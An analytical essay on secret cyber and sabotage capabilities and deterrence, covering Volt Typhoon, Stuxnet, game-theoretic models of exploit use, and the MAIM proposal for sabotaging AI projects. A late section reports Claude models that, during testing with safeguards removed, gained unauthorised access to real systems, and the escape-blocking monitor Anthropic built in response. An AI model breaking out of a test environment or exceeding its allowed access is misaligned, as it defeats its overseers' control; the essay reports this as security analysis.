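Rosenzweig was responding to the discovery of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. The group began gaining access to infrastructure organisations on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). Microsoft reported the intrusions in May 2023 and judged, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

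American agencies went further in February 2024. They assessed "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks to the equipment that runs physical systems, and they judged that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The intruders had been inside some of their networks for years, according to an NSA press release (2024).

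The group's behaviour suggests that it did not at first intend to send a signal. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the group took great care to avoid detection, and American officials saw the footholds as assets for a major confrontation, probably over Taiwan. China denied responsibility. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* notes that American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame a criminal group.

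At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan, the Wall Street Journal reported. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", in the passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. A former official told the newspaper that the delegation also took them as a warning about Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. All of this comes from unnamed Americans describing what they thought the Chinese meant.

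China most likely built the footholds to use in a war and hinted at them as a threat only after the Americans had found them. By then it gave up little by hinting, because American agencies had already described the danger publicly to persuade thousands of companies to look for intruders. Others see preparation as the whole purpose. The Record's *China may be rehearsing a digital siege, Taiwan warns* reports that Yuh-Jye Lee, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, said such operations may be real-world tests for paralysing infrastructure. Rosenzweig also thinks the scale of the intrusions suggests more than an attempt at influence, though he can easily imagine the United States staying out of a war over Taiwan for fear of disruption at home.

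The United States responded mainly by trying to remove the intruders. In December 2023, the FBI used a court order to delete malicious software from hundreds of home and small-office routers that the hackers had used to hide where they were coming from. The Justice Department announced the operation in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, and Rosenzweig points out that the FBI could clean the devices without their owners knowing. The agencies also published guidance on finding intruders who use a system's own tools. According to *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made power grid equipment in August 2026, which lets the government isolate or replace risky components. Volt Typhoon was probably only one of the reasons for the order, but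 the order is an example of suspicion leading to expensive checks.

These efforts did not end the access. The group had started building a second hidden network before the FBI operation and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). The group took over a router for a single session and then restored it, which left defenders little to find. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen tracked this network for three years and sent hundreds of warnings to victims. The group most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases and the communications that support American forces in the Pacific. According to sources cited in DiMolfetta's *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026), Energy Department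 facilities and utilities were also affected.

Many of the victims are also too weak to protect themselves. On a Lawfare podcast, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne said he could not imagine some of them achieving deterrence by denial within the next decade. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, an official at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, was still warning in October 2026 that hackers linked to Beijing wanted to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing".

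The doubt has lasted more than three years since the intrusions were discovered. One guarded laboratory would be easier to clear than a whole country's water plants and power companies. The doubt has led to a great deal of checking, but it is harder to judge whether it has led to restraint, because there has been no war over Taiwan in which the United States would have had to choose whether to intervene. Chinese officials complained that American support for Taiwan was increasing during the years of intrusion, so the footholds had evidently not reduced that support by then.

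### Why doubt rarely deters

A state with no capability can hint at one just as easily as a state that has it. In the earlier example, the target was 37.5 percent sure that the capability existed and would have given up only if it were at least 87.5 percent sure. To become that sure, it would need evidence almost twelve times as likely to come from a state with the capability as from a bluffer. A vague warning is about equally likely to come from either.

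An unexplained failure is better evidence that a rival has a sabotage capability. If such a failure were four times as likely when the rival had the capability, one failure would make the target 71 percent sure that it did, and two would make it 91 percent sure. But the rival usually has to commit sabotage to cause the failures, which is already an attack. A state with a known history of sabotage may get some of this effect without a new attack, because engineers will suspect it whenever something breaks. Kim Jong Un's reported inquiry into spies and imported chips may have been such a reaction.

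Repeated empty warnings make later threats less believable. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences, so American leaders might wrongly dismiss a threat against their AI projects as a bluff. He suggests that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and minor sabotage. That might work, but China would then be relying on demonstrations instead of uncertainty, and would lose the advantage of revealing nothing.

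Even a vague warning can weaken the sender's capability. Suppose the target responds by inspecting everything and, without knowing what to look for, cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 60 percent. If the target then goes ahead, the deterrer loses 50 on average instead of 30, so the warning is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of deterring the target. That threshold is lower than the 57 percent needed when disclosure leaves r at 0.5, but a hint is also much less persuasive than a disclosure. A general search may also uncover footholds that the deterrer was using to spy.

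Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage can help the deterrer even if no sabotage ever occurs, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection and has less left for research. They also think that a rival that hardens its project while refusing transparency and talks would confirm its hostile intentions. The first point is sound if the protection costs more than it is worth to the rival. The second is riskier, because a government with innocent aims would also protect its laboratories after hearing hints of sabotage, and might refuse inspections for fear of showing the saboteur where to strike. The deterrer could then mistake a reaction to its own threat for a bid for dominance.

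Doubt can also make the target imagine the worst. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A government that feared a rival was about to disable its forces might attack first. Sarah Kreps similarly argues that, before very capable AI arrives, states may misjudge each other because they cannot tell what their rivals can do. She would prefer a faster and more open race to a long period of ambiguity.

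The project's value to the target is the hardest limit to overcome. If the project costs 30 and is worth 1,000 to the target, raising its estimate of sabotage from 30 to 60 percent cuts its expected gain from 670 to 370, and it still goes ahead. It would stop only if its estimate reached 97 percent, which would require believing the sabotage was more reliable than it really was. Leaders might believe that if they were frightened enough, but they would then have a strong reason to hide the project better or to strike the rival before it could act.

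## Why secret capabilities tend to be used rather than threatened

A state that cannot safely demonstrate a sabotage capability or frighten a rival by hinting at it can still use it, or save it for a war. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) conclude that cyber operations are far more useful for winning a conflict than for warning a rival. They write about hacking a rival's nuclear command system (the sensors, headquarters and communications that leaders need to launch nuclear weapons), but their reasoning also applies to other capabilities that fail once the target knows about them.

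### Bargaining with a hidden advantage

The argument starts from Fearon's puzzle of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A war would cost each state 15, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to either side. Both would prefer any division that gives each more than 35 to a war.

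Now suppose one state secretly breaks into the other's command network and can paralyse its forces when a war begins. The attacker's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, which makes fighting worth 75 to it. The target doesn't know about the break-in, still thinks fighting is worth 35, and refuses to accept less. Together they want 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. If the target had known the truth, it would have expected to lose 5 by fighting, and both would have preferred a deal that gave the target 20 and the attacker 80.

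The attacker cannot get that deal by revealing the break-in. The target would clean its network and restore its chance of winning to 50 percent. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the target cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. If Japan had warned the United States of the attack in order to win concessions, the Americans could have dispersed their fleet.

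The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 140 percent, so together they expect 40 more than they can get. Secrecy prevents a deal in this example only because the war would cost them less than that, 30 in total. If it cost each of them 25, or 50 in total, they could still make a deal without the target learning about the capability.

Nuclear states compete through brinkmanship, even though a nuclear war would do far more damage than almost any prize is worth. Each side raises the risk of a war that neither wants and expects the other to back down. An attacker that has secretly disabled its rival's missiles sees less reason to back down, partly because it expects less damage if war comes. The rival thinks its missiles work and also stands firm. The danger is greatest between unequal states such as the United States and North Korea, where one side has the skill to break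 into the other's weapons systems and the other is willing to go to the brink.

What happens depends on whether the attacker has really broken in, whether the target finds a breach, and whether it can repair it. Gartzke and Lindsay expect these outcomes in a nuclear crisis:

| What the target finds | Attacker has not broken in | Attacker has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
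| A breach it cannot repair | The attacker gains from a false alarm, or the target strikes first | The target makes concessions, or strikes first |
| A breach it believes it has repaired | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

A secret capability can work as a threat when the target finds the breach and cannot repair it in time, for example because the attacker hid a device in hardware that is hard to reach. But the advantage lasts only until the target finishes its repairs, after which the target can break any promise it made under pressure. The target may also use its weapons before it loses them.

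Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a reputation for skill may deter some challenges. They think the United States probably gained such a reputation when Stuxnet became public and when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American spying. But American officials had not intended either disclosure. They condemned both for exposing secret methods, so a government that wanted the reputation would have to accept having its own methods exposed.

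No publicly known nuclear crisis has followed this path, although the secrecy of such operations would make one hard to recognise. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a review of the later debate, Schneider (2026) reports that case studies, experiments and wargames have found little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. She also thinks much of the writing on nuclear risk relies on unfounded guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react.

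Schneider argues that the danger depends on how the target has built its network. If a few large hubs control everything, an attacker can be confident of paralysing the target by disabling them, so it has more reason to strike deliberately. It cannot be sure of doing lasting damage to a network whose many small parts can reach each other by several routes. The 90 percent chance in the example is therefore plausible only against a centralised network. Centralisation still appeals to governments because it gives them tighter control at lower cost.

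### Using a capability now or saving it

A state that keeps its capability secret must still decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat this as a choice between using it now and waiting for a possibly better opportunity. Using the capability may expose it, but if the state waits, the target may happen to fix the flaw that the capability exploits.

They describe a capability by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its holder uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its holder does not use it. The stakes, s, measure how much the holder would gain by using it this year. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the likelihood of different stakes in future years, so its best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. (These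 letters have different meanings from those in the earlier examples.)

The value of the capability, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV,

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G(T) is the average gain in the years when they do, and w is the value today of a gain worth 1 next year. The first part covers years in which the holder uses the capability and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

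V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, as with the roll of a die. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and w is 0.9. The value of the capability depends on the threshold as follows:

| Use when stakes are at least | Chance of use in a given year | Average gain when used | Value of the capability |
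|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to use the capability when the stakes are 3 or more. In any year, using it is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so using it is better when s is greater than w(P − S)V. Here that threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 2 are just too low.

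Waiting is better when persistence is high, stealth is low and very high stakes come up occasionally. If stealth were 0.8, the same as persistence, using the capability would not shorten its life, so the holder should use it every year. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold would be 8, and the holder would use the capability in half of all years instead of two thirds. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics is more like this second case, because its most important events matter far more than ordinary ones. They therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by quiet years, since an attacker may be saving its best capabilities.

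They also predicted that as more people searched for flaws, persistence would fall and holders would use their capabilities sooner. Recent gains in AI-assisted discovery are a reason to take that prediction seriously. RAND's average life for a secret flaw implies a yearly persistence of about 0.87, while a life of six months implies about 0.14. If using the capability halves its chance of survival, that drop lowers the best threshold in the die example from 3 to 1, so the holder should use the capability in the first year, however low the stakes.

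Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out threats, but they are easy to add. In a year with stakes of 6, using the capability in the main example is worth 6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 8.1. Suppose the holder instead reveals it in a threat that is certain to win the full 6, and the revealed capability has a 10 percent chance of surviving the year. The threat is worth 6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.77, or about 6.5, which is less than quiet use because the capability is less likely to survive. If the threat had only an even chance of success, it would be worth about 3.5. Threatening is better only if using the capability brings other losses, such as retaliation, of more than about 1.6 in the first case or 4.6 in the second.

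Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes in the model are too vague to measure, since politicians tend to think every situation is important. They also point out that the model has no explicit term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany learned of the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In their own simplest model, gains and losses stay steady or shrink over time, and a state should use a cyber weapon at once or never, because waiting gives the target more time to fix the flaw with no prospect of a better occasion. When they let the gains vary at random, waiting was sometimes best. The case for saving a capability therefore depends largely on expecting a more important occasion, which governments find hard to estimate.

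Axelrod and Iliev also discuss a capability that did coerce a rival. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China supplied 97 percent of world exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in their own mines, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a capability it should have saved for something more important. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and in 2025 Chinese export controls on rare earths again caused shortages abroad. China could use this threat more than once because its customers were slow to end their dependence, whereas a laboratory can repair a software flaw much faster.

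### What players did with a secret exploit

Historians cannot easily study how leaders choose between using, saving and revealing such capabilities, because the records are secret. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied the choice in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* through a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising and moved forces into the area. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

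The researchers randomly gave teams an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command system, a vulnerability in their own, both, or neither. In the briefing, they told teams the exploit would probably work and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. They described the vulnerability in nearly the same words.

Among teams with only the exploit, 45 percent used it in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. Of the teams that also had a vulnerability, 92 percent used their exploit in the second scenario. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although their briefing did not say they had one.

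Players most often explained that they wanted to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the conflict than an air strike, because the neighbour might not notice it or know who was responsible. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, and four planned only other attacks. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's reading of CANOPY WING, the alleged American programme against Soviet command. In their reading, blinding the enemy made sense only as part of a larger strike, because the enemy would soon recover.

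Some teams also tried to use the exploit as a signal. One wrote, "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves." Those aims conflict, since a neighbour that did not notice the attack would learn nothing from it. Another planned to make a threat only after using the exploit, by admitting the attack and giving the neighbour three hours to withdraw.

Teams that held back mostly did so to save the exploit for later or because they feared nuclear retaliation. In the first scenario, teams that also had a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams without one, so fear of a similar attack restrained some of them. This fear had little effect once the crisis worsened.

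The exploit may also have made teams bolder with nuclear weapons. No team used them in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, and none of the others. These percentages are uncertain because only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons. Teams with only a vulnerability were more cautious, but some planned to let lower commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour attacked their command system, which would make an accidental launch harder to prevent.

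These results support Gartzke and Lindsay's claim that holders of such a capability prefer to use it, but the game may exaggerate the effect. The researchers deliberately gave players an unusually powerful exploit, and say one like it would be unlikely in reality unless the target had a highly centralised system. Teams faced no live opponent and no umpire judged their attacks, so no team could see its exploit fail. Only 15 percent of players called themselves cyber experts. In the second scenario, 60 percent of the teams with at least one cyber expert used an exploit, compared with 78 percent of the teams without one. Experts may trust exploits less, but the teams also differed in which capabilities they had received.

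### Stuxnet and Iran's enrichment programme

Stuxnet, a computer program, is the main case of a state using secret sabotage against a rival's project. It aimed to delay Iran's production of enriched uranium, which can be used as reactor fuel or, at high enrichment, in a nuclear weapon. Many reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet damaged some of the centrifuges at Natanz by speeding them up in short bursts, while the control panels showed nothing wrong. It went undetected for 17 months.

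Stuxnet's makers had good reason to use it quickly. It relied on four zero-days, and patching any of them might have made it less effective. If each had the average life RAND estimated for zero-days and Stuxnet needed all four, it would have had only a 56 percent chance of remaining usable for a year. It was also hard to detect once it was running. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, low persistence and high stealth both favour early use. Delaying Iran's nuclear work was also worth more before Iran could make a weapon than after.

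Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Gartzke and Lindsay, but did only modest damage. It disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within about two months. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by around six months. Software makers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery in 2010.

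Stuxnet could not have deterred Iran while it was hidden. A warning probably would not have worked either, since it would have threatened only a delay. If a government values success a year from now at 90 percent of success today, a six-month delay reduces the value of a project worth 100 to about 95. Few governments would abandon a nuclear programme to avoid that loss.

Iran did not give up enrichment after the discovery. It had nearly 20,000 centrifuges by 2015, when it agreed to remove about two thirds of them in return for relief from sanctions. That agreement is better evidence for the effect of sanctions and diplomacy than of sabotage. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme again. In April 2021 an explosion cut off the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the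 roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Stuxnet may also have encouraged Iran to build up its own cyber forces. Soon after Stuxnet became public, Iranian hackers damaged 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Axelrod and Iliev describe the Aramco attack as hasty and easy to detect, and suggest that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it would not remain passive. Aramco had largely cleaned up within four days, and its oil production systems were on separate networks. The attack still showed that a victim of sabotage may retaliate against somebody other than the saboteur.

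Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They would have had little reason to do so if 15 years of sabotage had either stopped the programme or persuaded Iran to abandon it. The bombing also shows how a weapon can stay effective after it is disclosed. The Pentagon had spoken openly for years about the heavy bomb it used against Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but Iran could not quickly move the plant or put more rock above it. Experts disagreed about how long the strikes would delay the programme.

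But Iran had kept enriching uranium despite the open threat of those bombs, so secrecy was not the only reason threats failed. Iranian leaders may have doubted that the Americans would attack, or valued the programme enough to accept the risk. American intelligence agencies did judge in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and fear of an attack could have been one reason. Sabotage could still have been worthwhile for those behind it if the six months it gained gave sanctions and negotiations more time to work.

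### Continuous contest as an alternative to deterrence

If cyber capabilities are better to use than to threaten with, states might do better to plan for constant use. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019) summarise the case for this in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber strategy, argue that deterrence has already failed below the level of an armed attack, because rivals hack each other there every day. They therefore recommend that states use cyber operations, instead of the threat of force, to keep gaining small advantages over rivals. They call this cyber persistence. Axelrod and Iliev use "persistence" differently, to mean the chance that an unused capability will survive.

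The US military adopted much of this approach in 2018, when Cyber Command published a strategy of confronting hostile hackers continuously and as close to their source as possible, which became known as persistent engagement. Losing any one exploit matters less under this strategy, because a force in constant contact with its rivals expects to lose exploits and keeps finding new ones. The strategy also suits short-lived flaws, which a state cannot save for long. But it gives a government no method for preventing a single act it could not tolerate, such as the completion of a dangerous project, because many small advantages may slow the project without stopping it.

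Defenders of deterrence answer that states give up on it too easily. In the Tantalus wargame that Booth and Reddie ran, players who planned a cyberattack were as likely to change their minds after a threat as players who planned a conventional attack. But players made far fewer threats to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a method that works.

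This is the strongest reply because the researchers observed people abandoning attacks they had already chosen. But those threats could involve any kind of punishment, including nuclear weapons. The result is evidence that states can deter hacking, not that they can use secret hacking to deter something else. Threats of cyber punishment were weaker than nuclear ones in the same game, so a government could accept Booth and Reddie's conclusion and still decide to use its exploits rather than threaten with them.

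The two views may also apply to attacks of different severity. Uribe and colleagues point out that fewer attackers can carry out more destructive attacks, which makes those attacks easier to trace and punish. Thousands of groups can steal passwords, and a government cannot punish them all. The political scientist Joseph Nye adds two ways to discourage an attack besides punishment and denial. Economic ties mean that an attack also hurts the attacker, and shared norms put the attacker's reputation at risk. None of these stops everyone, but Nye expects that together they deter more attacks than punishment does alone.

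Another idea, cumulative deterrence, combines threats with repeated use of force. Each attack wins something small, and over a long conflict the rival learns what to expect and has less reason to start trouble. This could suit the holder of secret capabilities, because each operation uses up an exploit but adds to the holder's reputation. Iran is a discouraging case, however. After Stuxnet, explosions at its nuclear sites and the killing of several of its nuclear scientists, much of which it blamed on Israel, Iran knew its enemies could sabotage the programme. It responded by digging deeper, spreading out its work and enriching more uranium.

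## Which ways of sabotaging an AI project can be shown in advance

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in a 2025 paper. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, or lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. The three think AI projects are so easy to disrupt that this threat could stop states from bidding for dominance, much as fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other.

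Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any state will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model. If they are right, states have less to gain from racing and less reason to sabotage a rival that races. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose AI systems did all of its AI research might turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

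MAIM arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from small and secret to large and open. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It could then move up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. In MAIM, any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project is a maiming attack. MAIM also calls for states to build a larger arsenal of cyberattacks, so that a government could disable a threatening project without bombing it.

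In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating sabotage gradually. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether.) A small attack gives the rival a chance to back down before a bigger one. The attacker may also be unsure whether small attacks will work, and can find out only by trying them.

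### Threats that depend on a hidden flaw

Espionage does not damage a project, but a government needs it to decide when to attack. The government could also show the rival some of what its spies had learned, to warn that it was watching. The rival's investigators would then look for everyone and everything with access to that information. They could cancel a stolen password within hours, but might need months to find a human spy or a well-hidden intruder. Even after losing these sources, the government could still learn what is visible from outside, such as the size of a building.

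In the MAIM paper, covert sabotage includes degrading a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. To make this threat believable, a government would have to convince the developer that someone could get access to the run. The developer would then check the staff and systems involved. It could restrict access within days and check its suppliers over the following months.

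A convincing demonstration of an overt cyberattack would reveal the flaw it exploits, which a careful developer could isolate in hours and repair in days or weeks. The attacker would still have its skill and its knowledge of any flaws it had not shown.

Even an undisclosed cyberattack may do limited damage. MIRI points out that a developer's computing hardware may vary in design and belong to several organisations, so one attack is unlikely to reach all of it. The defenders could also cut the power as soon as they noticed the attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet damaged only a minority of the centrifuges it might have reached. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, and conclude that states find it hard to severely damage a chosen target this way. Hendrycks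 and Khoja, however, say that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to well-funded governments. But a government that can easily steal from a laboratory may still find it hard to stop the laboratory's work.

### Restarting from a saved state

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. They also track its performance closely, so MIRI expects them to notice interference long before training ends. They could then resume from the last good copy. On this view, a developer whose training run is sabotaged loses only the work done since that copy, plus the time it takes to close the saboteur's way in.

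MIRI argues this from how training works, without offering measurements. The argument is strongest when the sabotage makes a model visibly worse. Developers who watch performance might miss a change that didn't affect ordinary results, such as the rare hidden flaw Delaney imagined in his review of the MAIM debate. If they found it late, they would have to go back to an older copy of the model, and they might not know which copies to trust.

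A saved copy also has to survive the attack to be useful. After Iranian drones hit Amazon datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI developer can easily avoid this loss by keeping copies in several places, but it cannot continue training until it has enough working machines.

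Repeated sabotage may achieve little if the developer can recover. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each successful attack delays the developer by 10 days, and the first attack has an 80 percent chance of success. The developer learns from every attempt, successful or not, so each attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before. The expected total delay then stays below 16 days, however many times the attacker tries.

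| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected delay from this attempt | Expected delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 40% | 4 days | 12 days |
| 3 | 20% | 2 days | 14 days |
| 4 | 10% | 1 day | 15 days |
| 5 | 5% | half a day | 15.5 days |

The expected total approaches 16 days and never passes it, however many attacks follow. In general, if a share r of the attack's chance survives each attempt, the total is

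10 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − r).

This gives the 16 days when r is 0.5, about 11 days when r is 0.25, and 80 days when r is 0.9. If r were 1, there would be no limit, because every attack would add another 8 days.

The total also depends on how long the developer takes to notice. If it took 60 days to notice an attack and had to go back to a copy from before it, each successful attack would set it back 60 days and the limit would rise to 96. A saboteur therefore gains more from staying hidden longer than from attacking more often, and warning the developer in advance would encourage it to look harder.

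This gives some support to the MAIM proposal's call for a larger cyber arsenal. Suppose a project needs 300 days of work, and the saboteur has a new, unrelated flaw to exploit every 30 days, each with an 80 percent chance of setting the project back 10 days. The project then loses an average of 8 days in every 30 and takes about 409 days. To stop it completely, the saboteur would need a new flaw about every eight days. This would work only if the developer learned nothing general from the attacks, which is unlikely because each one would give it more reason to isolate its systems.

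MIRI reports something similar from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a race to build advanced AI. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, but this only slowed both sides down. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes on datacenters halted AI development.

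He calls this a limited sample. He doesn't say how many games were played or compare games with and without sabotage. The organisers' assumptions largely determine how much damage an attack does in exercises like these, so the results may partly reflect what the organisers already believed. Still, the games suggest that people who think seriously about sabotage expect it to delay projects, and that players whose projects were sabotaged usually carried on.

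### How quickly AI developers harden

Recent evidence about the speed of repair comes from breaches that no state caused. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had removed the models' safeguards against hacking so that it could test their skills. A mistake in an outside tester's setup then let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

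Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August, a month after the disclosure. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company had moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It was also blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters, retiring old services and reducing the number of accounts with access to its model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

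Many of these measures would also hinder a foreign saboteur. Reducing the number of accounts and old services leaves fewer ways in, and blocking outgoing traffic makes a hidden intruder harder to control from outside. A month of such work could make useless a method a government had spent years preparing, even if the developer never learned of it.

But Anthropic had an easier task than it would have against a foreign intelligence service. It knew that its own models had caused the incidents and could study what they had done, whereas a skilled intruder tries to leave no record. The list of improvements also comes from the company itself, which on 31 August was still planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

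The breaches also showed a weakness that a developer cannot fix alone, its dependence on outside testers. According to ITPro, the Israeli testing start-up Irregular was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic responded by requiring its testers to follow new rules, including running tests without internet access, but it must still rely on them to comply. A saboteur that lost its access to a laboratory might find another route through a supplier, though naming that supplier in a threat would close that route too.

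Hardening took time away from other work. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests for several weeks. It also halted its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning after similar incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

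Anthropic has also delayed its new models by six weeks. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, planned to keep this delay until January and might then extend it. The company was also moving more than 100 additional people to security, safeguards and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Amodei said the delay was not a response to particular incidents, so it is not a measure of how much the July breaches set the company back.

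It does show that a leading developer will accept a long delay out of caution. Six weeks is 42 days, more than twice the total delay from endless attacks in the illustration. A saboteur might therefore gain more time from the developer's precautions than from the sabotage itself. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that protection slows a project down. The precautions would also make later sabotage less likely to work.

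AI may speed up repair further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a large project might have so many AI systems finding and fixing flaws that even a determined government could not break in. They also expect physical security and surveillance to improve. These are predictions, and attackers can also exploit the flaws that AI finds until somebody repairs them. But a leading AI project would be better placed to benefit than most organisations, because it would have the strongest models and good reason to use them on its own systems.

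### Weaknesses that everyone can see

Some weaknesses in an AI project are not secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to bury easily. These sites need enormous amounts of power and cooling. A rival can threaten them without revealing a flaw, since their owners already know that a missile could destroy them.

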